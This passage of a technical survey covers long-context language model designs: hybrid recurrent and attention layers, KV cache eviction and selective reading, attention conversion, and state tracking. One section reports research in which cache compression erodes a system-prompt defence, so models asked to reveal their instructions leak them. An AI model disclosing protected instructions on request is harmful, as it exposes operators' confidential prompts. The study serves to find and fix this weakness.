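A second experiment located where in the model a needle becomes available. Each text contained one of eight numbers. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the number from that layer's output vector for the last token. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 74.4% at one full-attention layer, then fell to 63.8% at the recurrent layer above it. The other hybrids showed the same pattern, with nearly all the large gains at full-attention layers.

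The classifiers reached 95.3% accuracy on the full-attention model and between 72.8% and 89.1% on the hybrids' best layers. The hybrids did not necessarily retrieve less, since such classifiers detect only information stored in a simple form.

### Why large windows slow the learning of retrieval

A few heads in the full-attention layers do much of the retrieval. When the model reaches the question in a needle test, these retrieval heads put much of their attention weight on the needle. Qiao and colleagues identified the two strongest retrieval heads in each hybrid model and traced them back through earlier stages of training.

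In most hybrids, the attention heads learned to concentrate on the needle fairly early. With 2,048-token windows, their attention stayed spread over many tokens for longer, and their parameters approached their later values more slowly. In separate short runs of 4,000 steps, the strongest retrieval head in the hybrid with 2,048-token windows received little training signal until about step 1,500. With shorter windows, the signal increased earlier.

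Qiao and colleagues propose an explanation similar to Xiaomi's, that long windows leave the full-attention layers with too little to learn, and call it "Large-Window Laziness". To check this, they used Llama-3.1-8B to measure how strongly predictions depend on tokens at different distances. The influence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens, but low and flat beyond that. A 2,048-token window therefore covers most of the text that helps with ordinary prediction, and the model gains little from learning to use earlier text. These results are consistent with the explanation, but they don't directly show that the missing training signal causes the delay.

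Some of the gaps between designs in Wang and colleagues' layer-ratio results may therefore reflect slow learning. They trained their larger models on about 77 tokens per parameter, less than the smallest budget in this study, where hybrids differed most. RetNet, for example, has the same fixed decay as Lightning Attention, but it produced almost no recall in their hybrids, while the Lightning Attention hybrid here ended up close to the others. MiniMax's hybrid with Lightning Attention also found needles almost perfectly, so fixed decay evidently doesn't prevent a hybrid from retrieving.

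Qiao and colleagues also tested how far they could reduce the share of full attention in the hybrid with 128-token windows. Increasing the number of windowed layers per full-attention layer from one to three barely changed the average loss. LongPPL got worse in small models, but this gap closed as the models grew. A deeper model still has several full-attention layers at the lower share, which may be enough.

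### Removing position encoding from the full-attention layers

If retrieval depends on the full-attention layers, improving those layers should help more than replacing the others. Qiao and colleagues removed the rotary position encoding from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with 128-token windows. These scores are for models with 0.66 billion parameters, and the RULER tests used 16,000 tokens:

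| Model | Short tests | RULER, needle tasks | RULER, frequent words | RULER, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 40.5 | 67.1 | 40.2 | 47.2 |
| Hybrid | 41.3 | 65.9 | 35.0 | 46.1 |
| Hybrid without position encoding in full attention | 41.3 | 82.3 | 0.5 | 52.9 |

The change raised needle scores by 16 points and did no harm on short tests. But the model could hardly find the most frequent words, a loss that isn't visible in the higher RULER average. With 32,000-token texts, its score on frequent words recovered to 14.3 after some further training, compared with 37.2 for the unmodified hybrid. The study didn't report results for a full-attention model without position encoding, so we can't tell whether the gain is specific to hybrids.

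DroPE similarly removes the position encoding from Olmo Hybrid late in training, which also raised scores on long texts. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a hybrid can work without the encoding because its recurrent layers process tokens in order and so provide information about position. Short-window attention layers with their own position encoding could also provide this information. Either kind of layer could make it easier for full attention to retrieve distant text, without storing that text itself.

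### Weighing the two accounts

Qiao and colleagues intervene directly on the layers, which gives better evidence about where information comes from than comparing final scores. The word-list tests on two other hybrids, whose recurrent state confused listed words with related ones, are consistent with their results.

Still, the result may not apply fully to Olmo Hybrid. Half of the layers in Qiao and colleagues' models used full attention, so the recurrent layers had less need to store distant text than those in Olmo Hybrid, which make up three quarters of its layers. The restricted models had only about 0.2 billion parameters. To match parameter counts, the researchers also shrank the Gated DeltaNet matrices to 2,116 numbers per head (46 × 46). Each head in Olmo Hybrid holds 18,432 numbers (96 × 192), nearly nine times as many, so its recurrent layers have more room for distant text. LongPPL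 on government reports mostly measures the reuse of specific details, so it could miss other benefits of recurrence.

The delay caused by large windows might explain Olmo 3's lower scores even if the recurrent state holds no distant information. Olmo 3's windows are twice as long as the longest that Qiao and colleagues tested. But it trained on roughly 870 tokens per parameter, and the gaps in Qiao and colleagues' experiments had mostly closed at such budgets. The delay would have to last longer in larger models or with longer windows to explain the whole difference.

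The full-attention layers probably do most of the exact retrieval in Olmo Hybrid too. How much its recurrent layers add at 64K tokens is an open question. They could be storing some distant content, marking position, or helping the full-attention layers train better. Limiting the recurrent layers to recent text, as Qiao and colleagues did with their own models, would test whether they help by storing distant content.

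### Comparisons with full attention in every layer

Kimi Linear offers more direct evidence of what a recurrent hybrid loses, because it was compared with a baseline that was trained with the same recipe and used full attention in every layer. Its developers reported no loss of capability. The released model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, so the evidence extends well beyond the 1.3 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues reached. Merrill and colleagues, who cite Kimi Linear, still thought that there was a lack of large-scale controlled comparisons between modern hybrids and transformers.

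Merrill and colleagues also used one protocol to test several released models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3. Falcon H1 runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer, while Qwen 3 is a transformer with full attention throughout.

| Model | Parameters | Full attention | Training tokens | RULER, 4K | RULER, 32K | RULER, 64K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
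| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 25% of layers | 6 trillion | 92.7 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion, 3 billion used per token | 25% of layers | 6 trillion | 88.5 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion, 3 billion used per token | 15% of layers | 25 trillion | 96.2 | 90.3 | 85.9 |
| Falcon H1 | 7 billion | Alongside Mamba-2 in all layers | 12 trillion | 92.0 | 83.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | All layers | 36 trillion | 95.5 | 90.1 | Not tested |

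On RULER at 32K tokens, Kimi Linear and Nemotron 3 Nano score the same as Qwen 3, although most of their layers are recurrent. A hybrid with full attention in only 15% of its layers can therefore handle RULER at this length. Falcon H1 has attention in every layer but scores lowest, so the number of layers with attention doesn't determine the ranking.

The models differ in size, data and training, so these scores can't be used to work out how much capability is lost. Some other results in the same comparison also look faulty. Kimi Linear scored 72.4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python, but 1.1 on translations of those problems into other programming languages. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 86.3 on school arithmetic but 4.6 on harder mathematics problems, on which the much weaker Falcon Mamba scored 18.2. Scores that low are more likely due to answers in an unexpected format than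 to a lack of ability.

### Memory that grows more slowly than the text

Some newer designs replace the fixed-size state with a memory that grows, but more slowly than a full KV cache. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a design that divides the text into chunks (of eight tokens, for example) and adds a summary token to the end of each. A summary token reads only its own chunk. Ordinary tokens read the most recent chunks in full and older chunks only through their summaries.

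The summaries of a 128K-token text take 64 MiB per layer if keys and values have 128 entries in each of 8 heads, as in the grouped-query layers described at the beginning. Full attention would need 512 MiB, and Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid needs about 1 MiB. The report's hybrid has three summary layers for each full-attention layer. On RULER at 128K tokens, it reportedly led a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet by 3.69% when both were trained from scratch and by 5.48% when the developers converted an existing model.

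This result gives some reason to think that a fixed-size state still limits a hybrid model at 128K tokens, even with full attention in every fourth layer. If only the full-attention layers handled distant text, a better record of it in the other layers should make little difference. However, the summaries could also help indirectly, by changing how the full-attention layers learn, and the result comes from the design's own developers.

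In *Neural Attention Search Linear* (Deng, Winje and colleagues, 2026), the model selects which parts of the text to store exactly. Each layer contains both full attention and Gated DeltaNet. The layer divides the text into blocks, averages the token vectors in each block and uses the average to compute a score for each kind of memory. If attention gets the higher score, the block's keys and values go into the cache. Otherwise the layer updates the recurrent state with the block and discards its keys and values. The layer then adds the outputs of the two memories. The model learns the scoring along with its other parameters.

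Deng and colleagues report that this improves results on long texts while keeping latency relatively low. The cache grows only with the blocks that the layer selects, so the saving depends on the text. However, the layer keeps or discards each block right after processing it, usually before any question about it appears. If it discards a block containing a phone number, later layers of the same kind cannot look up the number from the discarded entries, and the model has to rely on what other layers kept.

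## Removing memory from a model that is already trained

Unlike Neural Attention Search Linear, most released models never learned which parts of a text to keep, and their full-attention layers are designed to have every earlier token available. Developers who want to run such a model with less memory can delete entries from its KV cache, which is called eviction. They can also keep the whole cache but have the model read only selected entries for each new token, or convert the attention layers into ones that need less memory or compute, usually with some further training.

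These options save different amounts of memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache of a 32K-token text takes 4 GB. Deleting 90% of the entries reduces this to 0.4 GB, but the deleted entries are no longer available for later tokens. Selective reading keeps all 4 GB, so an entry skipped for one token is still available for the next. Conversion to recurrent layers removes the cache.

### How an eviction rule scores tokens

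The simplest rule is a sliding window with attention sinks, which goes by position alone. Most other rules compute a score for each cached token and keep the highest. SnapKV, a widely used rule, takes the attention weights that the last tokens of the prompt (often 32) give to each earlier token. A general form of this score appears in *DeferKV* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026):

`s_j = sum over i from 1 to W of η^(W−i) a_ij`

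Here a_ij is the weight that the i-th of W observing tokens gives to cached token j, and η is a discount of at most 1. Suppose three observing tokens give one cached token weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06, and give another the same weights in reverse order. Both cached tokens score 0.09 when η is 1. When η is 0.5, the first scores 0.07 and the second 0.04, because the latest observing token counts most.

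An older rule, H2O, adds up the attention each token receives from the whole prompt, which favours early tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, token 10 can receive attention from 990 later tokens, while token 990 can receive it from only ten. Two other rules do not use the question to decide what to keep. KeyDiff keeps the entries whose keys differ most from the rest, and KVzip keeps those that the model needs to reconstruct the text.

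A high attention weight doesn't always mean that deleting an entry does harm. Suppose a block of tokens receives a share a of the weight in one head, its values average μ, and the head's output is o. After the deletion, the remaining weights grow until they sum to one again, and the output changes by

`a/(1 − a) × (o − μ)`

If μ equals o, removing the block doesn't change the output, even if the block had half the weight. In *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced SnapKV's score with one based on this formula and left the rest of the rule unchanged. They compared the two on 96 combinations of task, model and cache size, keeping 5% or 10% of the entries. The new score helped in 72.6% of the cases where SnapKV had performed worse than the full cache, but in only 32.4% of the others. In the cases where SnapKV had performed worse, the new score raised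 performance by 0.69 points on average when the evidence was fairly self-contained and lowered it by 0.59 when the evidence was spread over parts of the text that depend on each other. Scoring entries one at a time can apparently discard part of a set that is useful only as a whole.

A rule must also divide the available memory among attention heads. *Predicting Future Utility* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces LU-KV, which sets each head's share in advance and keeps it the same for all later texts. To set the shares, the developers ran each model on 30 questions about an AI-generated Chinese novel excerpt of about 4,000 tokens and recorded which entries each head later used. They then gave more memory to the heads where keeping one more entry, in the order ranked by SnapKV or KeyDiff, preserved the most of what the head later used.

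### When the rule runs before the question arrives

A service that stores a long document for many users may have to shrink the cache before anyone asks about the document. The rule for shrinking it then has to keep the information that later questions are likely to need. A recurrent model has a similar problem when the question comes last, because it has to store information before it reads the question.

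SnapKV normally uses the question to decide what to keep, because its observing tokens come from the end of the prompt, where the question is. Two groups tested Ada-KV, which uses SnapKV's scores but divides memory unevenly among heads, on Llama-3.1-8B with 90% of the cache removed. The LongBench average fell by 2.2 points in *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), where the method could use the question, and by 9.1 points in the tests by Tang and colleagues, where it could not. The comparison is rough because the two groups got different scores for the uncompressed model (45.7 and 49.3), but the difference between the two drops is large.

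Tang and colleagues also ran RULER without giving the rules the question as input. The next table gives the rules' scores for Qwen2.5-32B on 16,000-token texts with 80% of the cache removed.

| Score and division of memory | Single needle (average of 3) | Multi-key needle, hardest version | Multi-query needle | Variable tracking | All 13 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
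| SnapKV, equal shares | 52.3 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 99.3 | 43.9 |
| KeyDiff, equal shares | 100.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 75.0 |
| SnapKV, LU-KV shares | 77.0 | 78.4 | 85.8 | 99.7 | 80.5 |
| KeyDiff, LU-KV shares | 100.0 | 46.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |

Without the question, SnapKV's observing tokens are the end of the document, which is unrelated to most needles. KeyDiff finds single needles perfectly, probably because a needle's key differs from the keys of the surrounding essays. In the hardest multi-key version, the filler is itself made of needles, so none stands out and KeyDiff's score falls to 1.0. Mamba-2 had the same weakness in Nvidia's comparison. How memory is divided matters about as much as how tokens are ranked, since dividing it as LU-KV does nearly doubles SnapKV's average score.

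Even a rule that takes the question into account must predict which entries the model will use when answering. Wang and colleagues measured this on 360 examples of summarisation and code completion, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each head, they listed the 512 prompt tokens that received the most attention from the ninth generated token onwards, then checked how many of these they would have selected using the attention from each earlier token. The overlap rose by 5.2 percentage points between the last prompt token and the first generated one. Each further generated token added only 0.7 points on average.

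DeferKV waits until the model has generated one token before deleting anything from the cache, so it keeps the full cache for one more step. In reported tests, it scores up to 3.6% higher than the best competing rule on LongBench and up to 8.0% higher on RULER.

### How an average can mislead

Lin and colleagues report results for each LongBench task separately, which shows how unevenly eviction affects them. These are the scores of Qwen3-0.6B under KeyDiff:

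| Cache removed | Passage retrieval | TriviaQA | TREC | Average of 16 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 70.4 | 20.0 | 30.9 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 28.1 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 62.8 | 46.0 | 23.1 |
| 75% | 6.0 | 59.6 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 52.6 | 1.5 | 13.4 |

In the passage retrieval task, the model reads 30 passages and must name the one that matches a summary. Removing a quarter of the cache halves the score, and removing three quarters brings it close to the 3.3 expected from guessing. The TriviaQA score falls much more slowly, perhaps because the model learned some of the answers in training. With SnapKV, which had access to the question in these tests, the small model still scored 75.5 on passage retrieval after 90% of the cache was removed, so it can do the task with very little memory if the right entries remain.

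The score on TREC, a question-sorting test, rises from 20.0 to 54.5 before it falls. With 25% removed, the average across the 16 tasks falls by 2.9 points, but it would have fallen by 5.0 if TREC had stayed at 20.0.

The same task produces an apparent improvement in Llama-3.1-8B. When KeyDiff removes a quarter of the cache, the model's average score rises from 45.7 to 47.7. Its TREC score rises from 29.0 to 63.0, which adds 2.1 points to the average and so accounts for the whole gain. Eviction probably didn't make the model better at sorting questions, because Tang and colleagues measured 72.5 on TREC for the same model with a full cache. The 29.0 may reflect a problem with the prompt or the answer format, which deleting some examples happened to reduce.

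### What survives when 90% is gone

Tang and colleagues tested rules for removing 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's cache before the model processed the question. With the best rule, LU-KV using SnapKV's importance scores, the model's LongBench score fell from 49.3 to 44.7. With the same importance scores, it fell to 40.2 under Ada-KV and to 38.0 under PyramidKV, which gives deeper layers less memory.

Model family seems to matter more than size for how well a model tolerates eviction, at least under KeyDiff. With 90% removed, Qwen3-14B lost 55% of its average score, almost as much as the 57% that Qwen3-0.6B lost, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 23%.

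Lin and colleagues report a smaller loss with VECTOR, which can be added to existing removal rules. A token's key and value come from the same vector, so a linear formula fitted in advance can estimate the value from the key. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula captures about 70% of the variation in the values. VECTOR makes room for more tokens by keeping only the key for some of them and estimating their values. The keys have to be exact because softmax magnifies errors in them. At a nominal removal rate of 90%, VECTOR keeps both key and value for 5% of tokens, only the key for 10%, and neither for 85%.

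With KVzip as the underlying rule, this kept 45.2 of 45.7 points on LongBench without seeing the question. Part of this result again comes from TREC, where the score doubled from 29.0 to 58.0. Without that gain, the average would have fallen by 2.3 points instead of 0.5. The same combination lost much more on RULER, a harder retrieval test, where it scored 56.0 at 128K tokens, against 80.2 for the full cache.

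The memory saving is also smaller in practice so far. The developers' software writes the estimated values back into the cache, so it uses 0.6 GB for a 32K-token text instead of the intended 0.4 GB. Storing only the keys would give the same answers but require new low-level code.

### Instructions that disappear first

Tests with one question per text can't show whether an eviction rule deletes one instruction and keeps another. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction rules on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. The models stopped following some kinds of instruction at much lighter compression than others. Llama3 almost always followed language instructions under light compression, but it quickly got worse at this as the rule deleted more of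 the cache, especially when the prompt contained several instructions.

The researchers then studied system prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts before every user's message. These are a natural target for compression because the same text serves many conversations. Each system prompt in the experiment consisted of a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, followed by a directive on how to answer. The researchers applied eviction only to the system prompt. They first gave the model an ordinary request, then asked it to reveal its instructions.

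The models kept following the directive well even under heavy compression, but the defence failed at much lower compression. With little compression, they revealed almost nothing. As compression increased, they repeated more of the directive, until too little of it remained in the cache for them to reproduce it. The risk of a leak is therefore greatest at intermediate compression, where a test of ordinary requests would miss the problem.

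The researchers counted the surviving entries and found that SnapKV and the rule that keeps only the first and latest tokens had deleted far more of the defence than of the directive, which explained much of this. When the directive came first, the models followed it less well, though the pattern did not simply reverse. K-Norm, a rule that scores tokens by the length of their keys, deleted both parts about equally but still did badly because it chose the wrong tokens within each part.

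Exempting some important words from deletion reduced the leaks without enlarging the cache, as did deleting a similar share of each instruction. Both changes reduced directive following only slightly. They require a developer to identify the important words or the instructions in advance, which is feasible for a system prompt but harder for a long document.

### Reading selected entries and keeping the rest

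Selective reading avoids the need to predict future questions, because the model chooses again for every token it writes. The best-known example is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in September 2025 with its model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A small additional component, the indexer, computes a score for each earlier token:

`I_ts = sum over j of w_tj × ReLU(q_tj · k_s)`

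Here q_tj is a short query computed from the current token t for the indexer's j-th head, k_s is a short key for the earlier token s, and w_tj is a weight. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attention layer then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128K-token text. The indexer still compares the current token with every earlier one, but each comparison takes much less computation than in the main attention.

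DeepSeek added selective reading to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with full attention, through further training. It first trained only the indexer to imitate the model's attention weights, then trained the whole model with selective reading on 944 billion tokens. Finally, it repeated the later stages of training with the same recipe as before.

| Test | Full attention | Selective reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
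| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. The largest, on HMMT, is less than one problem out of 30. DeepSeek attributes the lower scores on HMMT and GPQA-Diamond to shorter written reasoning, and says the gap closes with versions of the new model that write about as much as the old one. The new model also had more training than the old one, which could hide a small loss. Many of these tests use short prompts, so they are weaker evidence about performance on 128K-token documents than a test like MTOB would be.

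Some methods combine deletion and selective reading. RocketKV first evicts part of the cache and then, for each new token, reads only part of what remains. The second step saves work, but it can't recover entries that the first step deleted. Lin and colleagues measured a LongBench average of 50.1 for Qwen3-14B with the full cache. With RocketKV, the average was 49.1 with 75% of the cache deleted and 46.9 with 90% deleted. Ada-KV also scored 46.9 at 90%.

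### Converting attention layers

Many conversions replace softmax attention with linear attention. One such method, LoLCATs, needs only 40 million tokens of training because it adds small trainable matrices to the model and keeps a short sliding window alongside the linear attention. Other methods use between 20 million and 100 billion tokens. Most conversions aim to match the original model, and researchers report how much of its score the converted model retains.

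In August 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared such models with an alternative that needs no training, in which each original model attends only to the first four tokens and the latest 60. Earlier studies had mostly compared conversions with windows that left out these first tokens, known as attention sinks. The second score column below gives the average over six tests with short inputs, including MMLU.

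| Method | Training tokens | MMLU retained | Average retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-token window with sinks | None | 93.2% | 99.0% |
| LoLCATs | 40 million | 83.2% | 97.5% |
| QRWKV6 | 350 to 700 million | 92.4% | 99.1% |
| Llamba | 8 to 12 billion | 91.5% | 98.6% |
| Mamba in the Llama | 20 billion | 67.7% | 86.7% |

The untrained window matches or beats almost every conversion. The QwQ-32B row in the detailed results is doubtful, though, because all its windowed scores are identical to the original model's, while the ten other models lost between 2.8 and 6.2 points on MMLU. Without QwQ-32B, the window retains 92.5% of MMLU performance on average, so the conclusion hardly changes.

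These results say more about the tests than about the value of a 64-token memory. In each of the six tests, the software compares the probabilities of a few given answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The picture is different when models have to write out solutions to the arithmetic problems in GSM8K:

| Original model | Full attention | 64-token window | 512-token window | Best converted version |
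| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.1 | 0.0 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.0 | 0.1 | 58.8 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 2.7 | 49.2 | 0.6 |

With a 64-token window, the problem leaves the window after a few lines of working, and the model can no longer access the numbers it needs. A 512-token window holds most problems and their solutions, but three of the four models still lose between 15 and 34 points. The prompts also contain five worked examples, and a model without access to them may answer in the wrong form, so part of the loss could come from the form of the answer rather than the arithmetic.

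The converted models do better at writing short programs. On HumanEval, the best conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.1 and the 512-token window scored 39.6, compared with 64.0 for the original. For every model, the 512-token window averaged higher than the conversions over the two tests, but it stores eight times as many tokens as the 64-token window that did well on multiple-choice questions.

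Neither approach retrieves distant text reliably. In one needle test with 4,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token window found the needle 9.2% of the time, and the LoLCATs version found it 4.2% of the time. The study didn't test conversions that keep some full-attention layers, which would be the natural way to restore retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a converted hybrid would beat a window. When MiniMax tried adding windows to M2 while keeping some full attention, the model still scored lower on long texts.

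### Deleting earlier reasoning text

GSM8K solutions are short, and a window removes the oldest text. In agent tasks, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought before each action, such as a web search or a command, and then receives the result. To save space, many programs delete the earlier reasoning instead of the oldest text, and send back only the actions and results. This shrinks the cache for any model without changing its layers.

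MiniMax tested the effect on M2 in 2025 by running the same model with its earlier reasoning kept or deleted:

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench (web research) | 72.0 | 66.0 |

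All five scores fall, but by very different amounts. The 2.2-point drop on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance. The drop on BrowseComp is almost certainly real if MiniMax used all 1,266 questions, since the standard error of the difference would then be about 1.9 points. The drops may differ because progress on a coding task is visible in the edited files, which the model can reread. In web research, much of the progress is learning which leads have failed, and those conclusions may appear only in the reasoning.

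MiniMax designed M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so deleting that reasoning also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. A model trained to write down its conclusions before the reasoning is deleted might lose much less. Testing this would require comparing two otherwise matched models, one trained with the deletion and one without it.

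## Tracking changes step by step, where recurrence helps

Recurrent models do badly when they have to return one of many items from earlier in the text. State tracking makes a different demand: the model has to apply a sequence of changes in order and work out the resulting situation. This program is an example:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
a, c = c, a
c, e = e, c
a, b = b, a
```

Each of the last three lines swaps two variables. The first swap makes a 2 and c 0, the second makes c 4 and e 0, and the third makes a 1 and b 2. The order matters. If the first two swaps were reversed, b would end up as 4 instead of 2. Someone working this out by hand can forget each line after applying it. Five values have only 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to record the current one, however long the program is.

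Looking up an array entry, by contrast, takes only one step, but a model that reads the index last must have kept the whole list. For example, a program might define a list of bits, set `a` to 36 and then output `bits[a]`. RULER's variable-tracking task is also closer to repeated lookup than to tracking changes, because its variables never change once they have a value.

### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

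Since information in a transformer never moves down to a lower layer, a 32-layer model that applied one swap per layer could follow only 32 swaps. It can follow more by merging neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then merging pairs of those, and so on. This takes 6 rounds for 64 swaps and 10 for 1,024. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, cite earlier studies in which trained transformers used parallel methods like this. But longer programs need more rounds, so a fixed number of layers still limits how long a program the model can follow.

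No one has proved that a cleverer method couldn't work in a fixed number of rounds. The question involves two classes of problems. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take any number of inputs and count them. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes only two inputs. Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Tracking swaps of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that a fixed-depth circuit for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Merrill and colleagues therefore conclude that transformers can't track arbitrarily long sequences of swaps if TC0 ≠ NC1, a standard but unproven assumption.

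The argument also has little bearing on programs of ordinary length. Even if each round of merging took three layers, a 32-layer transformer would have room for ten rounds, enough for 1,024 swaps. Within that range, the important questions are whether the model learns such a method in training and how many examples it needs.

### How a negative eigenvalue swaps two values

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that Mamba is also limited to TC0, even though its recurrent layers update their state one token at a time, which seems ideal for this task. In Mamba, a token can scale the numbers in the old state and add new content, but it can't swap those numbers. The result of several swaps can depend on their order, but scaling a number by 0.9 and then by 0.5 gives the same result as scaling in the reverse order, so a circuit can combine all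 the scalings without working through them one by one.

DeltaNet's update can mix the numbers in the state, because it multiplies the old state by I − β k kᵀ. Suppose the state holds the values 7 and 3, and the key k is (1, −1)/√2. Merrill and colleagues use this key to compare two settings of β:

```
β = 1:  [ 1/2  1/2 ]   turns (7, 3) into (5, 5)
        [ 1/2  1/2 ]

β = 2:  [  0    1  ]   turns (7, 3) into (3, 7)
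        [  1    0  ]
```

Both matrices keep the sum of the values at 10, but they multiply the difference of 4 by different factors. The factor is 1 − β, an eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix scales vectors that stay on the same line. With β between 0 and 1, the layer can shrink the difference to zero but can't reverse it. With β at 2, the eigenvalue is −1, so the difference becomes −4 and the two values swap. In 2025, Grazzi and colleagues proposed allowing β up to 2, which doesn't enlarge the state or the update.

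Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested whether models learn to track state from ordinary next-token prediction. They trained models with 280 million parameters on 15,000 Python sessions of up to 64 commands. The sessions shuffled five variables, with occasional print statements that revealed part of the current arrangement. In sessions of 128 commands, only DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. A transformer and DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues both failed.

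One head in layer 12 of the trained DeltaNet kept β close to 2 at most tokens. When the researchers gradually restricted that head to non-negative eigenvalues, accuracy fell sharply, but restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. This shows that the model tracked changes with the swap mechanism, using a very small part of its state.

### Olmo Hybrid's three synthetic tests

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on swap programs, on array lookups and on a task that combines them. In the combined task, five variables hold positions in a list of bits. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then give the value of `bits[a]`. If a starts at 36 and b at 23, swapping them once makes entry 23 the answer. The table gives accuracy at the hardest settings, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both.

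| Model | Swaps | Array lookup | Combined task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Falls quickly with length | Near 100% | Falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet | Near 100% | 67.6% | Falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 22.3% | 67.2% | Similarly weak |
| Hybrid | Near 100% | 100% | Near 100% |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36.3% | 100% | 57.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

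The transformer fails as the number of swaps grows, and the recurrent model fails as the array grows. An array of 128 bits takes only 16 bytes, so the recurrent model's state is almost certainly large enough to hold it. Its failure on lookups resembles the failures on phone books. The hybrid handles all three tasks only with negative eigenvalues. Without them, it still retrieves array entries perfectly, but its accuracy on the combined task falls nearly to chance.

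A hybrid can solve the combined task in two ways. Its recurrent layers can compute which position *a* holds after the swaps, and attention can then read that entry. Or attention can first fetch the five bits, and the recurrent layers can then swap the bits instead of the positions. Merrill and colleagues prove that one switch between the two kinds of layer is enough, in either order. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer alone can't solve the task at every length. A recurrent model alone can't either, because the array eventually becomes too large for its state.

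They also prove a more general result for models that receive extra blank tokens after the input. Barrington's theorem reduces every problem in NC1 to composing swaps of five elements. With enough blank tokens, attention can carry out this reduction and the recurrent layers can compose the swaps, so the hybrid can solve every problem in NC1, including working out whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true. Transformers remain limited to TC0 even with the blank tokens.

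The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, and the tests show that training can find them when the data consists of such programs. For the tasks with swaps, the training data also contained checks that revealed intermediate values, a method taken from Siems and colleagues. Web text rarely reveals intermediate values so regularly.

### Errors that build up over long sequences

A layer that can represent a swap may not be able to repeat it a thousand times. If β is 1.98 instead of 2, each swap shrinks the difference between the two values by 2%, and after 100 swaps only 13% of it remains.

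Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, show that a large class of recurrent layers can't correct such errors. They call a layer affine if, for a given token, it multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a vector, neither of which depends on that state. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet are both affine. Now take a sequence that changes nothing overall, such as swapping a and b twice. If the states c₁ and c₂ represent two arrangements exactly, the sequence must return each of them to itself:

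`A c₁ + u = c₁ and A c₂ + u = c₂, so A (c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂`

Because the matrix A leaves the direction from c₁ to c₂ unchanged, the layer preserves the arrangement but also any error that an imperfect update has introduced along that direction. If the state starts at c₁ and each step adds an error towards c₂ of 0.1% of the distance between them, the state lies halfway between the two after 500 steps. A decoder that picks the nearest state then cannot reliably identify the correct one.

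In a state-dependent layer, the effect of an update also depends on the old state, for example because the layer applies a curved function such as tanh. Such a layer can treat states near c₁ differently from those near c₂ and can pull a slightly wrong state back to the nearest correct one.

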